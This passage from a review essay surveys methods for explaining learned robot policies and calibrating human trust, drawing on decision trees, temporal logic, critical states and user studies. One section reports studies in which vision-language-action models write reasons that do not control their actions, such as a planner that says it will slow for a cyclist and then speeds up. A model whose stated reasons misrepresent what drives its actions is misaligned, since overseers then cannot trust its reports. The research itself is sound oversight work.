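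Booth and colleagues had not tested their recommendations when they made them. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested a related idea from mathematics teaching, where pupils who explain and correct a wrong answer tend to remember the material better. Participants learned two grid games used in the closed-loop study. One group predicted the robot's route in each test, a second predicted the route and explained the prediction, and a third saw a route the robot would not take, explained what was wrong with it and corrected it. Narayan chose the wrong routes from mistakes people commonly made in the earlier study.

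The experiment found no significant difference between the groups. Thirty of the 39 participants returned about a day later for a second test. The two groups that had written explanations gave slightly more correct answers than in the first test, and the group that hadn't written any gave slightly fewer. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but differences this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59), and the groups in the second test had only 8 to 12 people. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

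The written explanations were more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, for example, that a detour was too long to be worth it. Only two mainly copied what they had seen. This supports the assumption that viewers infer a robot's aims, at least in games where they know in advance which features matter.

These wrong routes showed mistakes that people make about the robot, not failures of the robot itself. Seeing them helps a learner understand what the robot is trying to do, but to learn where the arm fails, the technician would have to see the arm's errors.

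### Dangers the policy has not recognized

The critical-states method and HIGHLIGHTS both depend on the robot's own Q-values, so they can't pick out a danger the robot hasn't learned about. Suppose the arm can put an instrument in any of four trays. If the wrapper is torn, the true values are 10 for the inspection tray and 2 for each of the others, so the best value is 6 above the average. An arm that hasn't learned to notice tears might estimate 9, 10, 9 and 10, which puts the best value only 0.5 above the average. The torn wrapper then never appears among the arm's critical states, and the technician has to notice that it is missing.

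If the arm had instead learned that a torn wrapper matters but linked it to the wrong tray, the method would show her the example and she would see the mistake. The method therefore exposes confident errors much better than gaps in what the arm has learned. The Pong results fit this pattern, since people reacted strongly to a wrong action and hardly at all to a missing state.

Their weak reaction may have been partly reasonable, because a situation can be missing for harmless reasons. The system may have grouped it with a more critical state, or never encountered it while collecting examples. If sorting an item takes 50 time steps, a run of 10,000 steps covers 200 items, and there is a 37% chance that none of them has a torn wrapper. Suppose the technician starts out 90% sure that the arm has learned about tears, and that an arm that has learned about them would include one in its ten examples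 half the time. If she sees none, she should still be 82% sure. That drop is small, given that an arm that hasn't learned about tears could put a contaminated instrument in a clean tray.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a policy through critical states demands a lot of the viewer, who must know the task well and guess correctly which other states the robot would rate as critical. They suggest modelling how people make that guess and showing further states to correct it. They leave open whether to trust a policy that performs well but has strange critical states, though they suspect it will fail somewhere outside its training data.

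Demonstrations chosen to teach the viewer the robot's reward function don't depend on gaps between Q-values, but they assume that the robot acts optimally for that function. A robot arm can have the right reward function and still drop clear plastic because it can't detect the edges. No set of reward weights explains that failure, so a viewer who has inferred the weights perfectly won't predict it.

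A more direct remedy is for the expert to supply the situations. The technician could list the ones she considers critical, stage a few of each and watch what the arm does. If it put a torn wrapper in the clean tray, she would see the mistake. People do notice wrong actions like this, and she would no longer have to spot a gap in someone else's selection. However, staging situations takes her time, and she can only stage dangers that occur to her. Torn wrappers would be near the top of her list, but she might leave out a clear plastic clamp because it looks like an ordinary instrument to her.

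## Explaining a learned policy by rules and stated reasons

The technician can stage a clear clamp only if she thinks of it. She would have less to guess if she could read the rule the arm follows.

Designers can use rules to explain a robot's policy in two ways. They can build the policy from rules, so that the text a user reads also controls the robot, or they can keep a neural network in control and fit rules to its behaviour afterwards. Some recent vision-language-action models also write out reasons before the robot moves. Researchers have begun to test whether these reasons control the robot, as they appear to.

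### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drives the robot's actions, and predicting those actions correctly is not enough. For example, if an arm places instruments by length alone, and every sterile instrument one week happens to be long, the rule "sterile items go in the clean tray" may predict every placement that week. It is still not a faithful explanation, because the arm does not respond to sterility.

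She can test an explanation by changing one thing at a time. If the stated reason for using the clean tray is that its wrapper is intact, tearing the wrapper should make the arm choose a different tray.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, apply a similar test to reasons that a robot writes down. They call the reasons mechanistically faithful if overwriting one changes the action to match, and if the camera image affects the action only through the reasons. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only that a judge finds the scene, the reasons and the action consistent. Mechanistically faithful reasons always pass that check if the judge makes no mistakes, but a robot can also pass it without using its reasons to choose its actions.

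### Policies written as decision trees

A decision tree is a set of questions with an action at the end of each path. An arm that treated every item in the running example properly could follow a tree with three rules:

- Is the wrapper torn?
  - Yes: put the item in the inspection tray.
  - No: is the item transparent?
    - Yes: turn it under the lamp, then place it.
    - No: place it at once.

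#### Distilling a network into a tree

Engineers can distill a trained network into a decision tree by recording what the network does with each item and fitting a tree to the record. The fitting program picks the question that best separates the network's actions, then repeats this within each branch.

Suppose the network follows the three rules exactly, and the record covers 160 metal items, one with a torn wrapper, and 40 plastic items. With no questions, the best single guess is "place at once", which is wrong for 41 of the 200 items. Asking whether the item is transparent leaves one error, and also asking about the wrapper removes it.

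To keep trees small, engineers often make the program drop questions that correct very few errors. If each question had to correct at least two of the 200 items, the program would drop the one about the wrapper. The remaining tree would still match the network on 99.5% of the items, but the technician would wrongly conclude that the arm ignores torn wrappers. An arm that did ignore them would yield the same tree, so she can't tell a safe arm from a dangerous one from the tree unless the engineers record many more torn wrappers.

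The ambiguity disappears if the tree itself controls the arm, because a question missing from the tree can't affect what the arm does. But a distilled tree may perform worse than the network. Small differences between their outputs can lead the arm into positions the network never reached during recording. Engineers can run the network on those positions, add its outputs to the record and fit the tree again.

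#### Training a tree directly

The alternative is to train the tree by reinforcement learning from the start. This is difficult because a small change to a yes-or-no question usually changes no answers, so the training algorithm can't tell which way to adjust it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, used a kind of tree that gets round this with graded answers. At question $i$, the weight on one of the two branches is

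$$y_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (w_i^\top x - b_i)}}$$

where $x$ is the list of features, $w_i$ sets how much each one counts, $b_i$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the answer changes around it. Suppose the sorting arm scores each item's transparency from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5 and $\alpha = 10$. An item that scores 0.6 gives the "transparent" branch a weight of 0.73. Raising the threshold to 0.55 lowers the weight to 0.62, and the algorithm can use that difference to decide which way to move the threshold.

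Graded answers over many features would make the tree hard to read, so each question uses only one feature, and the tree rounds the answer to yes or no when it acts. The algorithm still uses the graded answers to calculate its adjustments. Each path ends in a set of probabilities over actions, and training penalizes the tree for spreading them widely. Trees with a single action at the end of each path would be easier to understand, but they didn't perform as well in training.

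Large trees are easier to train than small ones, so Paleja and colleagues trained large trees and then removed redundant checks, which made the trees smaller without changing their behavior. For example, if a tree has already found that an item is longer than 18 cm, it doesn't need to check whether the item is longer than 15 cm.

#### What readability costs

They tested these trees in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soups together. The table shows average scores over 50 simulated games, in which each policy played with its artificial training partner.

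| Kitchen | Tree | Neural network | Tree's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier forces the players to pass items to each other | 315 | 403 | 22% |
| Players can work separately or together | 171 | 295 | 42% |

The shortfall is large, but readability may not explain all of it. The networks were also trained differently, with a varied population of partners. In the second kitchen, a strategy the researchers programmed by hand scored 408, well above both. Nobody showed that this strategy would fit into a small tree, but its score suggests that training is at least part of the problem.

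The trees also used ready-made inputs and actions that a hospital arm would not have. They received named facts, such as what each player was holding, instead of camera images, and they chose among whole steps such as "get an onion". The sorting arm would need another network to turn an image into "wrapper torn", much as in a concept bottleneck. If that network missed the tear, the arm would put the forceps in the wrong tray even though it followed its three rules perfectly.

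### Showing the rules during teamwork

A decision tree may be easy to understand when someone has time to study it, yet still hinder someone who is busy with a task. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied both situations in Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and build with them. A person and a software-controlled partner worked together on a house of 89 pieces. The partner could gather wood and stone and make tools, but only the person could build.

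The partner used two decision trees, each with four possible endings, one to guess what the person was doing and the other to choose its own next step. The researchers wrote the trees by hand as a stand-in for learned ones, so the experiments test whether people can use a tree, not whether a robot can learn one.

#### Watching the partner

In the first experiment, 48 people each watched about ten minutes of play under three conditions. They saw no explanation in the first, a short status message such as "Chop Birch Wood" in the second, and the partner's full trees with the active path highlighted in the third. Every two minutes the game stopped for questions about what was happening, how the partner made decisions, what it would do next, and what it would do if the situation were different.

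Explanations did not significantly change people's answers about what was happening, since people could already see both players' views of the game. Both kinds of explanation improved people's understanding of how the partner decided, the trees more than the messages. Only the trees improved predictions of what the partner would do (p < 0.05).

The predictions are the most relevant result for calibrated trust, because a technician who can predict the arm's next action knows when to step in. But these participants only watched, and the tree had four endings, which is about as simple as a useful tree can be.

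#### Working with the partner

In the second experiment, 30 players with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house alone, then three more times with a partner. The partner was the same program each time and only the explanation changed, but the players believed they had three different partners. The researchers divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices based on their solo build times.

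Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with no explanation. They also finished faster with messages than with trees, which were no better for them than no explanation. Explanations slowed experts down (p < 0.05). Half the players saw only the tree for the partner's own actions, while the others also saw the partner's guesses about what the player was doing. This extra information slowed experts further.

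The researchers suggest that reading an explanation took more of the experts' attention than it was worth, because the experts could already anticipate a helpful partner. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure what experts expected. The groups were small, and the researchers divided them only after noticing two clusters in the solo times. Even the "novices" knew the game, so the results may not apply to people meeting a robot for the first time.

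The players' opinions didn't match their performance. Both experts and novices rated the partner with the trees as more intelligent than the one without explanations, and felt closer to it. Players who saw only the tree for its actions also trusted it more (p < 0.05). Since every partner ran the same program, the display must have accounted for much of the difference in perceived intelligence. Someone with only the questionnaires would have recommended the trees to everyone, including the experts, even though the trees slowed them down.

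### Letting people edit the tree

The 2024 Overcooked study also included an experiment with 50 people, some of whom could change the partner's rules as well as read them. Each person played four games in each kitchen. Between games, one group edited the partner's tree of rules. A second group saw the tree after the partner had retrained itself for five minutes, a third saw a tree that never changed, and a fourth played with the same unchanging tree but could not see it. A fifth group played with a neural network and could not see how it worked.

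In the kitchen with the barrier, the neural-network group had higher best scores than every group with a tree. In the other kitchen, it beat every group except the one that could edit its tree. People who edited did significantly better there than people with the unchanging tree, and their scores rose over the four games (p < 0.01). In later games in the barrier kitchen, some of the people who edited also beat the neural-network group's best result.

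Seeing the tree without being able to change it gave people no measurable advantage over not seeing it. The pruned trees had only two or three endings, so length was probably not the obstacle. One possible reason is that people who could see a poor strategy still had to play with it. With only ten people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

The same would hold for the sorting arm. A technician who reads that the arm places every item at once knows to check the torn wrappers, but she has to keep checking them. If she can add the question about the wrapper herself, she can fix the problem in a minute without new demonstrations. This requires a reliable wrapper feature and an interface she can use. Participants gave the editing screen an average usability score of 58 (standard deviation 28). People familiar with decision trees improved more in the kitchen where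 cooperation was optional.

Trust matched performance more closely here than in Minecraft. In the second kitchen, people trusted the neural network more than the tree they couldn't see or the one that retrained itself, and they generally rated partners higher when they scored better. This is reassuring, but people played four games and could see their score, which gave them far more evidence than a technician gets about rare items. No group came near the 408 points the hand-programmed strategy scored.

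### Formal specifications

A tree gives one decision at a time. Engineers who care about a whole run often use temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. In signal temporal logic, $G$ means "at every moment in this interval" and $F$ means "at some moment in this interval". A specification for the sorting arm might read

$$G_{[0,30]}(\text{grip force} < 5) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(\text{item in correct tray})$$

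A formula can require, for example, that the grip force stay below 5 newtons for 30 seconds and that the item be in the correct tray at some point in that time. Engineers can learn such formulas from examples of behaviour, or use them to constrain a robot's plans. Each symbol has an exact meaning, and a program can often check whether a run satisfies the formula.

Many researchers go further and describe such formulas as readable by people. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, argues that they can be suitable for interpretable models because they are easy to convert into natural language. The formula above is easy to put into words, but it is harder to notice that an arm would still satisfy it if it placed the forceps in the correct tray after 10 seconds and took them out again after 12.

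Noticing such gaps is called validation, which means checking that a specification captures what people want. Verification means checking that the robot meets the specification. A computer can do much of the verification, but someone who knows the job has to judge whether the specification is right.

#### How well people check a specification

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 people could validate specifications for a team's movements in a game. Each participant saw 30 game positions in which the team had to capture a flag while avoiding stationary opponents. Each position came with a specification, shown as a formula, indented English or a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan the specification allowed would win and, if not, whether the specification allowed a losing plan or ruled out all plans.

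People were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average. Participants tended to give that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which are the ones a safety check needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan.

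People preferred the English version, but none of the three formats led to significantly better answers. Translating a robot's logic into ordinary language may therefore not be enough to make it understandable. A translation can explain what a symbol means, but the reader still has to work out everything the rules allow.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since people were on average only negligibly more confident when they were right. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logic, were highly confident and no less so when they were wrong. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher accuracy (0.28).

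Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers claiming that temporal logic made systems interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

#### Making people show their work

In a follow-up with 55 people, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested a remedy drawn from teaching. Some participants had to draw three routes that satisfied a specification and won before calling it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. For some of these participants, a program also checked that each route satisfied the specification. A control group answered without drawing routes.

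| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with automatic checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing routes took about twice as long. Overall accuracy was 65%, better than the 50% expected from guessing. The 65% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three. Their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

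Asking for three winning routes may have been a mistake, since they show only that a specification permits success. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for a way it could get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a computer find them by generating routes that only just satisfy the specification. With the computer's help, the technician would again judge selected examples, as she does with critical states, but the computer would select them by how narrowly they satisfy the rules instead of by the robot's own estimates of what matters.

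Both studies used abstract games, and most participants were new to the logic. Siu and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to real robots, and a technician might do better with rules about her own trays. But the participants' tasks were simple, with small grids and opponents that didn't move. Even when a formula is exact, short and easy to translate, people may not be able to find its gaps, so engineers who call a formula readable should show what readers can do with it.

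The Minecraft results are consistent with this. People there used a tree to predict a partner's next step, which requires following only one path, while validation requires considering every path at once. The technician may therefore use the arm's rules to predict what it will do with the item in front of her, but still miss the rare combination of conditions that leads to a mistake.

### Reasons that a robot writes before it acts

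A large vision-language-action model can produce text, although it is not a set of rules. A reasoning model of this kind first writes a few sentences about the scene and the plan, often called a chain of thought, and then generates movements with that text as part of its input. For the sorting arm, the text might be "The wrapper is torn, so this goes in the inspection tray." Developers use such reasoning mainly because it helps on long tasks, in which small errors build up and instructions are hard to turn into movements, as *Do What You Say* (2025) explains.

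If $o$ is what the robot observes, $z$ is the text and $a$ is the action, the policy has two parts:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The second part depends on both the text and the observation, so the network can learn to choose the action directly from the image and make little use of the text it has just written. The text may still be sensible, because the network also learned from examples of sensible text.

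Foutter and colleagues separate functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how it chose the action. Training a robot to write reasons could improve its performance without making those reasons a true account of any particular movement. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) points out that a person can always rewrite a robot's reasoning, but this corrects the robot only if its later actions depend on the text.

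*Do What You Say* examines a different gap, between the written plan and the physical result. The arm might write "place the clamp in the left tray", try to do so and drop the clamp. The text would be faithful because it guided the attempt, but the technician would still be wrong to treat it as a prediction of the result.

#### Cutting, replacing and correcting the text

One test, described in *Fast ECoT* (2025), forces the robot to act after only some of its reasoning steps and compares that action with the one it takes after all of them. A large difference means the remaining steps mattered. In simulated tabletop tasks, the action the robot took with no written reasoning was notably close to the one it would have chosen after the full text. The researchers think this is probably because they started from a model that could already act without reasoning.

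A more controlled test replaces only the text of the model's reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning about navigation with a fixed passage about a right-turn exit, ending in a decision to turn right. The images and instructions stayed the same, so any change in the decision must come from the text.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes experiments that altered the reasoning text of the robot model DeepThinkVLA. Removing the text changed the robot's action in 18.6% of cases, and replacing it with gibberish did so in 22.2%, so the text had some influence. But correcting the reasoning did not detectably improve how often the robot completed its tasks, and reversing a statement, such as changing "grasp" to "release", shifted the actions unpredictably.

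This result is worse for explanation than the percentages suggest. If gibberish changes an action, the action depends on the text, but not necessarily on its meaning. A technician who corrected "wrapper intact" to "wrapper torn" would want the arm to switch to the inspection tray, not to move differently in a way she couldn't predict. DeepThinkVLA had even been trained with reinforcement learning to strengthen the connection between its reasoning and its actions.

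#### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues examined the same problem in models that plan a car's path. They first compared, on 200 scenes, versions of a driving model from before and after reinforcement learning had improved its planned paths. The paths often improved even where a human judge found that the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge whether each step fits the next. It checks the description of the scene against the image, the justification against the description, the chosen manoeuvre against the justification, and the planned path against the manoeuvre and the justification. They rewarded a driving model for passing these checks as well as for planning accurate paths. The table gives results on about 20,000 German driving scenes, after training on American ones.

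| Training | Average path error | Reasoning consistent at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Rewarded for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Also rewarded by Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Consistency improved a great deal, while accuracy fell slightly. But nearly four in ten explanations still failed at some step, and, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, passing every check doesn't prove that the explanation determined the path. A further limitation is that another language model judged the explanations, though it agreed with the majority of human annotators on most examples.

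They came closer to testing causes by editing dangers into 66 of the scenes, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. A faithful planner should respond by changing both its reasons and its path. The planner trained with Pinocchio changed both appropriately in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an existing driving model. That is about five scenes against three, too few to show that the new training helped. The low rates for every model matter more than this difference, although none had trained on artificially edited images. In one scene, a planner wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

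These tests compared planned paths with images, and no car drove the paths. The evidence on robot arms comes largely from simulation. Still, the results from 2025 and 2026 give the technician good reason to treat the arm's text as a clue rather than a report. If the text reads "torn wrapper, inspection tray" and the arm heads for the clean tray, the conflict is a useful warning. She learns less when the text and the movement agree, because an arm that sorts by length could still describe the wrapper correctly and go to the right tray.

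### Reading a network's internal features

Engineers can also look for reasons in the network's internal activity instead of its text. The failure detectors described earlier use that activity, but they don't show what the robot has recognized or misidentified. To find out whether the arm's network registers a torn wrapper, engineers could train a similar detector on the network's activity as it processes images labelled "torn" or "intact".

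Even if the detector worked well, its explanations might not be faithful, because a network can carry information that it never uses to choose an action. To check, the engineers would have to intervene, as with the written reasons. They could turn on the activity that normally accompanies a torn wrapper while the arm holds an intact item, and see whether the arm moves toward the inspection tray.

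## Whether these methods make trust more accurate

Suppose engineers run that test and find that the arm's internal signal for a torn wrapper really does control which tray it uses. They can now show the technician a true reason for each placement. Whether her trust becomes more accurate also depends on her. For explanation and disclosure, the chain from a robot's design to a person's reliance rests on four premises:

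1. What the robot discloses is accurate.
2. The person attends to it and understands it.
3. She revises her trust in the right direction.
4. Her reliance follows her trust.

If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance of holding ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). Researchers often test one or two premises and assume the rest.

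### Is the disclosure accurate?

A robot's explanations are easiest to make accurate when it plans with an explicit model. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes a program that fills in sentence templates with the same probabilities a simulated robot uses to decide, so the sentences necessarily match the decision. A vision-language-action model has no such list of probabilities, and the tests of written reasoning suggest that its stated reasons often don't control its movements.

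Researchers who test explanations on people seldom check whether the explanations are true, and people can find a false explanation convincing. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies of human-robot interaction that involved theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. None of the studies examined whether the information people received matched the robot's actual reasoning, and none reported how many interactions succeeded and how many failed. The sample is small, and some of the review's criteria were crude (a study with 100 participants automatically counted as having tested consistency).

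### Does anyone notice it and understand it?

Accurately displaying a robot's reliability may not change how much people trust it. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people guide a simulated drone along a road to check for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the surface or look at the image themselves. In good weather, the drone was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and its reliability fell to 50%, while people who checked the images themselves still got about 86% right. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

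This indicator was correct, continuous and visible, but it hardly affected what people did. The 28 people who had only the indicator to guide them inspected by hand 15% of the time in good weather and 22% in the storm, which is not a significant difference. Some of them may have noticed the change but still chosen automatic inspection because it was faster and they had a time limit of eight and a half minutes.

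Explanations can also be a disadvantage when time is short. Nayyar (2020) points out that a robot that explains itself while guiding people out of a building might persuade more of them to follow, but might also slow them down. Emergency workers learn to avoid conversation for that reason.

Understanding is even harder, because the word can mean different things. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) surveys research on what a supervisor needs to know, besides a machine's recommendation, to decide whether to accept it. The survey identifies seven kinds of information: similar past cases, the change in input that would alter the output, the inputs that mattered most, confidence, past performance, uncertainty, and the machine's logic.

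Two of the papers that Cancro and colleagues cite seem to agree that confidence information helps people calibrate their trust. But "confidence" meant the machine's past performance in one paper and how closely the present case matched the training data in the other. If the sorting arm displays "90%" for a clamp, the technician could take it to mean that the arm got 90 of its last 100 items right or that this clamp closely resembles its training data, and the two measures can differ for a new kind of clamp. Counting the studies in which "confidence" worked would therefore combine different treatments. Cancro and colleagues sorted the information without pooling the results, so their survey can't show how much any one kind improves reliance.

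### A faulty robot that reported its doubts

Wang and colleagues measured both what people thought of a robot and how they behaved when working with it. They recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each person searched a simulated town with a robot scout, in three missions of eight buildings. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and the person then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to search the town again from the beginning.

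Some people had a robot that was always right, and others had one with a faulty camera that missed armed gunmen, so the robot called some dangerous buildings safe. About one in six of the faulty robot's recommendations was wrong. Each kind of robot gave its recommendation alone, with a confidence figure ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or with a report of what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

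| What the faulty robot added | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| Confidence figure | 6.15 | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Sensor readings | 6.07 | 82% | 87% | 94% |

People who got only verdicts from the always-right robot rated its ability at 6.39. So people trusted a robot that was wrong one time in six almost as much as a perfect one, provided it explained itself. Based on the ratings alone, this looks like overtrust.

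The decisions suggest otherwise. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that were wrong, $a$ the share of right ones that people followed, and $b$ the share of wrong ones they followed. Then

$$\text{followed} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b, \qquad \text{correct} = (1-e)\,a + e\,(1-b)$$

With $e = 1/6$, the averages in the table imply that people who heard only verdicts followed about 78% of the right recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones, while those who also heard confidence figures followed about 96% and 28%. These estimates are rough, because teams that failed had to repeat buildings and so may have met a different share of errors. But the difference between the groups is large, and it means those who heard confidence figures were much better at telling when to rely on the robot.

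The three groups did not differ significantly in the overall share of recommendations they followed. This is weak evidence either way, because someone who followed every right recommendation and rejected every wrong one would have followed 83%, close to the share in all three groups.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the explaining robot more because it was more useful, which seems fair. A scout that signals doubt when it is about to be wrong is a better partner than one that doesn't, even if their cameras are equally bad. But a trust rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't show whether someone believes the robot's verdicts are right or believes she can tell which ones are.

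People who saw confidence figures also rated their understanding of how the robot made its decisions higher, at 5.51 compared with 3.66 for those who heard only verdicts. But the figures contained no information about how the robot decided. Nobody could have worked out from "78%", for example, that the camera was broken. The researchers relied on self-reports and acknowledge that they don't know whether anyone's understanding was real.

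The confidence figures were useful because the robot had sensors besides its camera. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might pick up unfriendly talk, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong conclusion. A sorting arm whose only camera can't detect the edge of a clear clamp has no second sensor to provide conflicting evidence.

### Why a rise in trust does not show calibration

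Let $c$ be the robot's capability and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the success rates a person expects before and after an explanation. If her expectation rises, it ends up closer to the truth only when

$$\frac{t_1 + t_2}{2} < c$$

The arm now places 70% of clear plastic parts correctly. An explanation that raises the technician's estimate from 50% to 80% makes it more accurate, because the error falls from 20 percentage points to 10. An explanation that raises the estimate from 65% to 90% makes it less accurate, because the error grows from 5 points to 20. An experimenter who records only that trust went up can't tell these cases apart.

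Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*. Their four-legged robot guide dog wore a harness and spoke short remarks written by a language model, such as "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away. Continue forward." Twelve people followed it along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each made six runs under three conditions: remarks about obstacles every three seconds, remarks about obstacles and the planned route every three seconds, or remarks about both every two seconds, drawn from a longer stretch of camera images. After each run, they answered 14 questions about trust and 7 about the explanations.

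Trust correlated at 0.949 with satisfaction with the explanations. The researchers conclude that improving explanations is critical to increasing trust. But the same people answered both sets of questions moments apart, and anyone who enjoyed the walk might have rated everything highly. Every run included spoken explanations, so there were no runs without them for comparison. The study also didn't measure how people relied on the robot or compare their trust with how often it guided them safely.

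The differences between conditions were modest. People were more satisfied with route information every three seconds than every two (3.74 against 3.26 out of 5). After correction for multiple comparisons, neither the difference in trust between these two conditions nor the gain in satisfaction from adding route information to the remarks about obstacles was significant. Sighted people felt overloaded by the more frequent remarks, but the only two blind or visually impaired participants did not report this.

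Some of the explanations were wrong, as when the robot occasionally announced turns that weren't there. Its detector also missed walls and support beams, and a few people had minor collisions. Yet both blind or visually impaired participants said its definite way of speaking made them trust it more, and one said that "it wasn't guessing". The language model was instructed to use at most eight words per remark, and for each obstacle it received only the type, distance and direction, with no measure of certainty, so the robot would have sounded just as sure when it was wrong. One sighted participant noticed a mismatch between the robot's words and its route, and became less satisfied with the explanations.

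Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't establish whether it is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) measured calibration this way, but acknowledges that a direct assessment needs independent evidence of how well the system performs. A technician who expects the arm to get 90% of plastic parts right will report that her trust is about right, because she would already have changed it if she thought otherwise.

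### Telling people what a system can't do

A more direct test compares people's judgments with a system's record. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this with 418 UK adults in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, after registering their hypotheses. Each participant judged 15 predictions by software that classifies images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the software, and a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy it was, and they estimated its accuracy. Those with the most accurate estimates could win a small bonus.

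The researchers introduced the software to five groups in different ways. The first group saw no examples, the second saw two confident predictions, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

They then measured how far people's ratings were from six benchmarks, including the software's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases each person had seen. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Compared with showing no examples, showing the limitation made a significant difference on only three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. It made no significant difference on a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers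 allowed for differences between people. The abstract calls the effect on case-by-case ratings reliable, but the discussion more accurately calls the differences inconsistent.

The set of 15 cases a person happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people picked up on the quality of the predictions, but much of the effect could come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated every prediction at 70%, people whose set was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated and people whose set was 50% accurate would be off by 20 points, even though nobody had noticed how accurate the predictions were. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

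People's trust did not appear to become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The statistical models of calibration over time did not fit reliably, so this conclusion rests on the trust ratings themselves. Participants also never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from.

That is the main reason for caution in applying the result to robots. The technician can open the tray and see where the forceps went. She also knows instruments far better than most of these participants knew skin lesions, and she will work with the arm for months. But the limitation the participants saw has a close parallel in her work, since a smear on the lens may change what the arm does with an item that looks the same to her. The study suggests that telling her about this once, before she starts, will have at most a small effect. It measured only ratings, so we can't tell from it whether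 she would check more items after a smear.

### Prompting people when their reliance looks wrong

If a constant display fades into the background, a system could speak up only when someone seems to be making a mistake. Okamura and Yamada built this into their drone. Let $p_R$ be the robot's chance of success and $p_H$ the person's chance of success without it, and let $\hat p_R$ and $\hat p_H$ be her estimates of the two. They define overtrust as

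$$\hat p_R > \hat p_H \quad \text{and} \quad p_H > p_R$$

A technician overtrusts a robot arm when she thinks it is better at a task than she is, but she is actually better. She undertrusts it in the opposite case, when the arm is better but she thinks she is. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it ignores errors that don't affect who does the work. For example, if she sorts plastic correctly 98% of the time and expects the arm to be right 90% of the time when it would be right only 70% of the time, she overestimates the arm but will still choose to do the job herself.

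The system can't observe her estimates, so it infers them from her choice. If she delegates, it assumes she thinks the robot is better. In the experiment, it gave a cue when a participant had delegated wrongly at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two.

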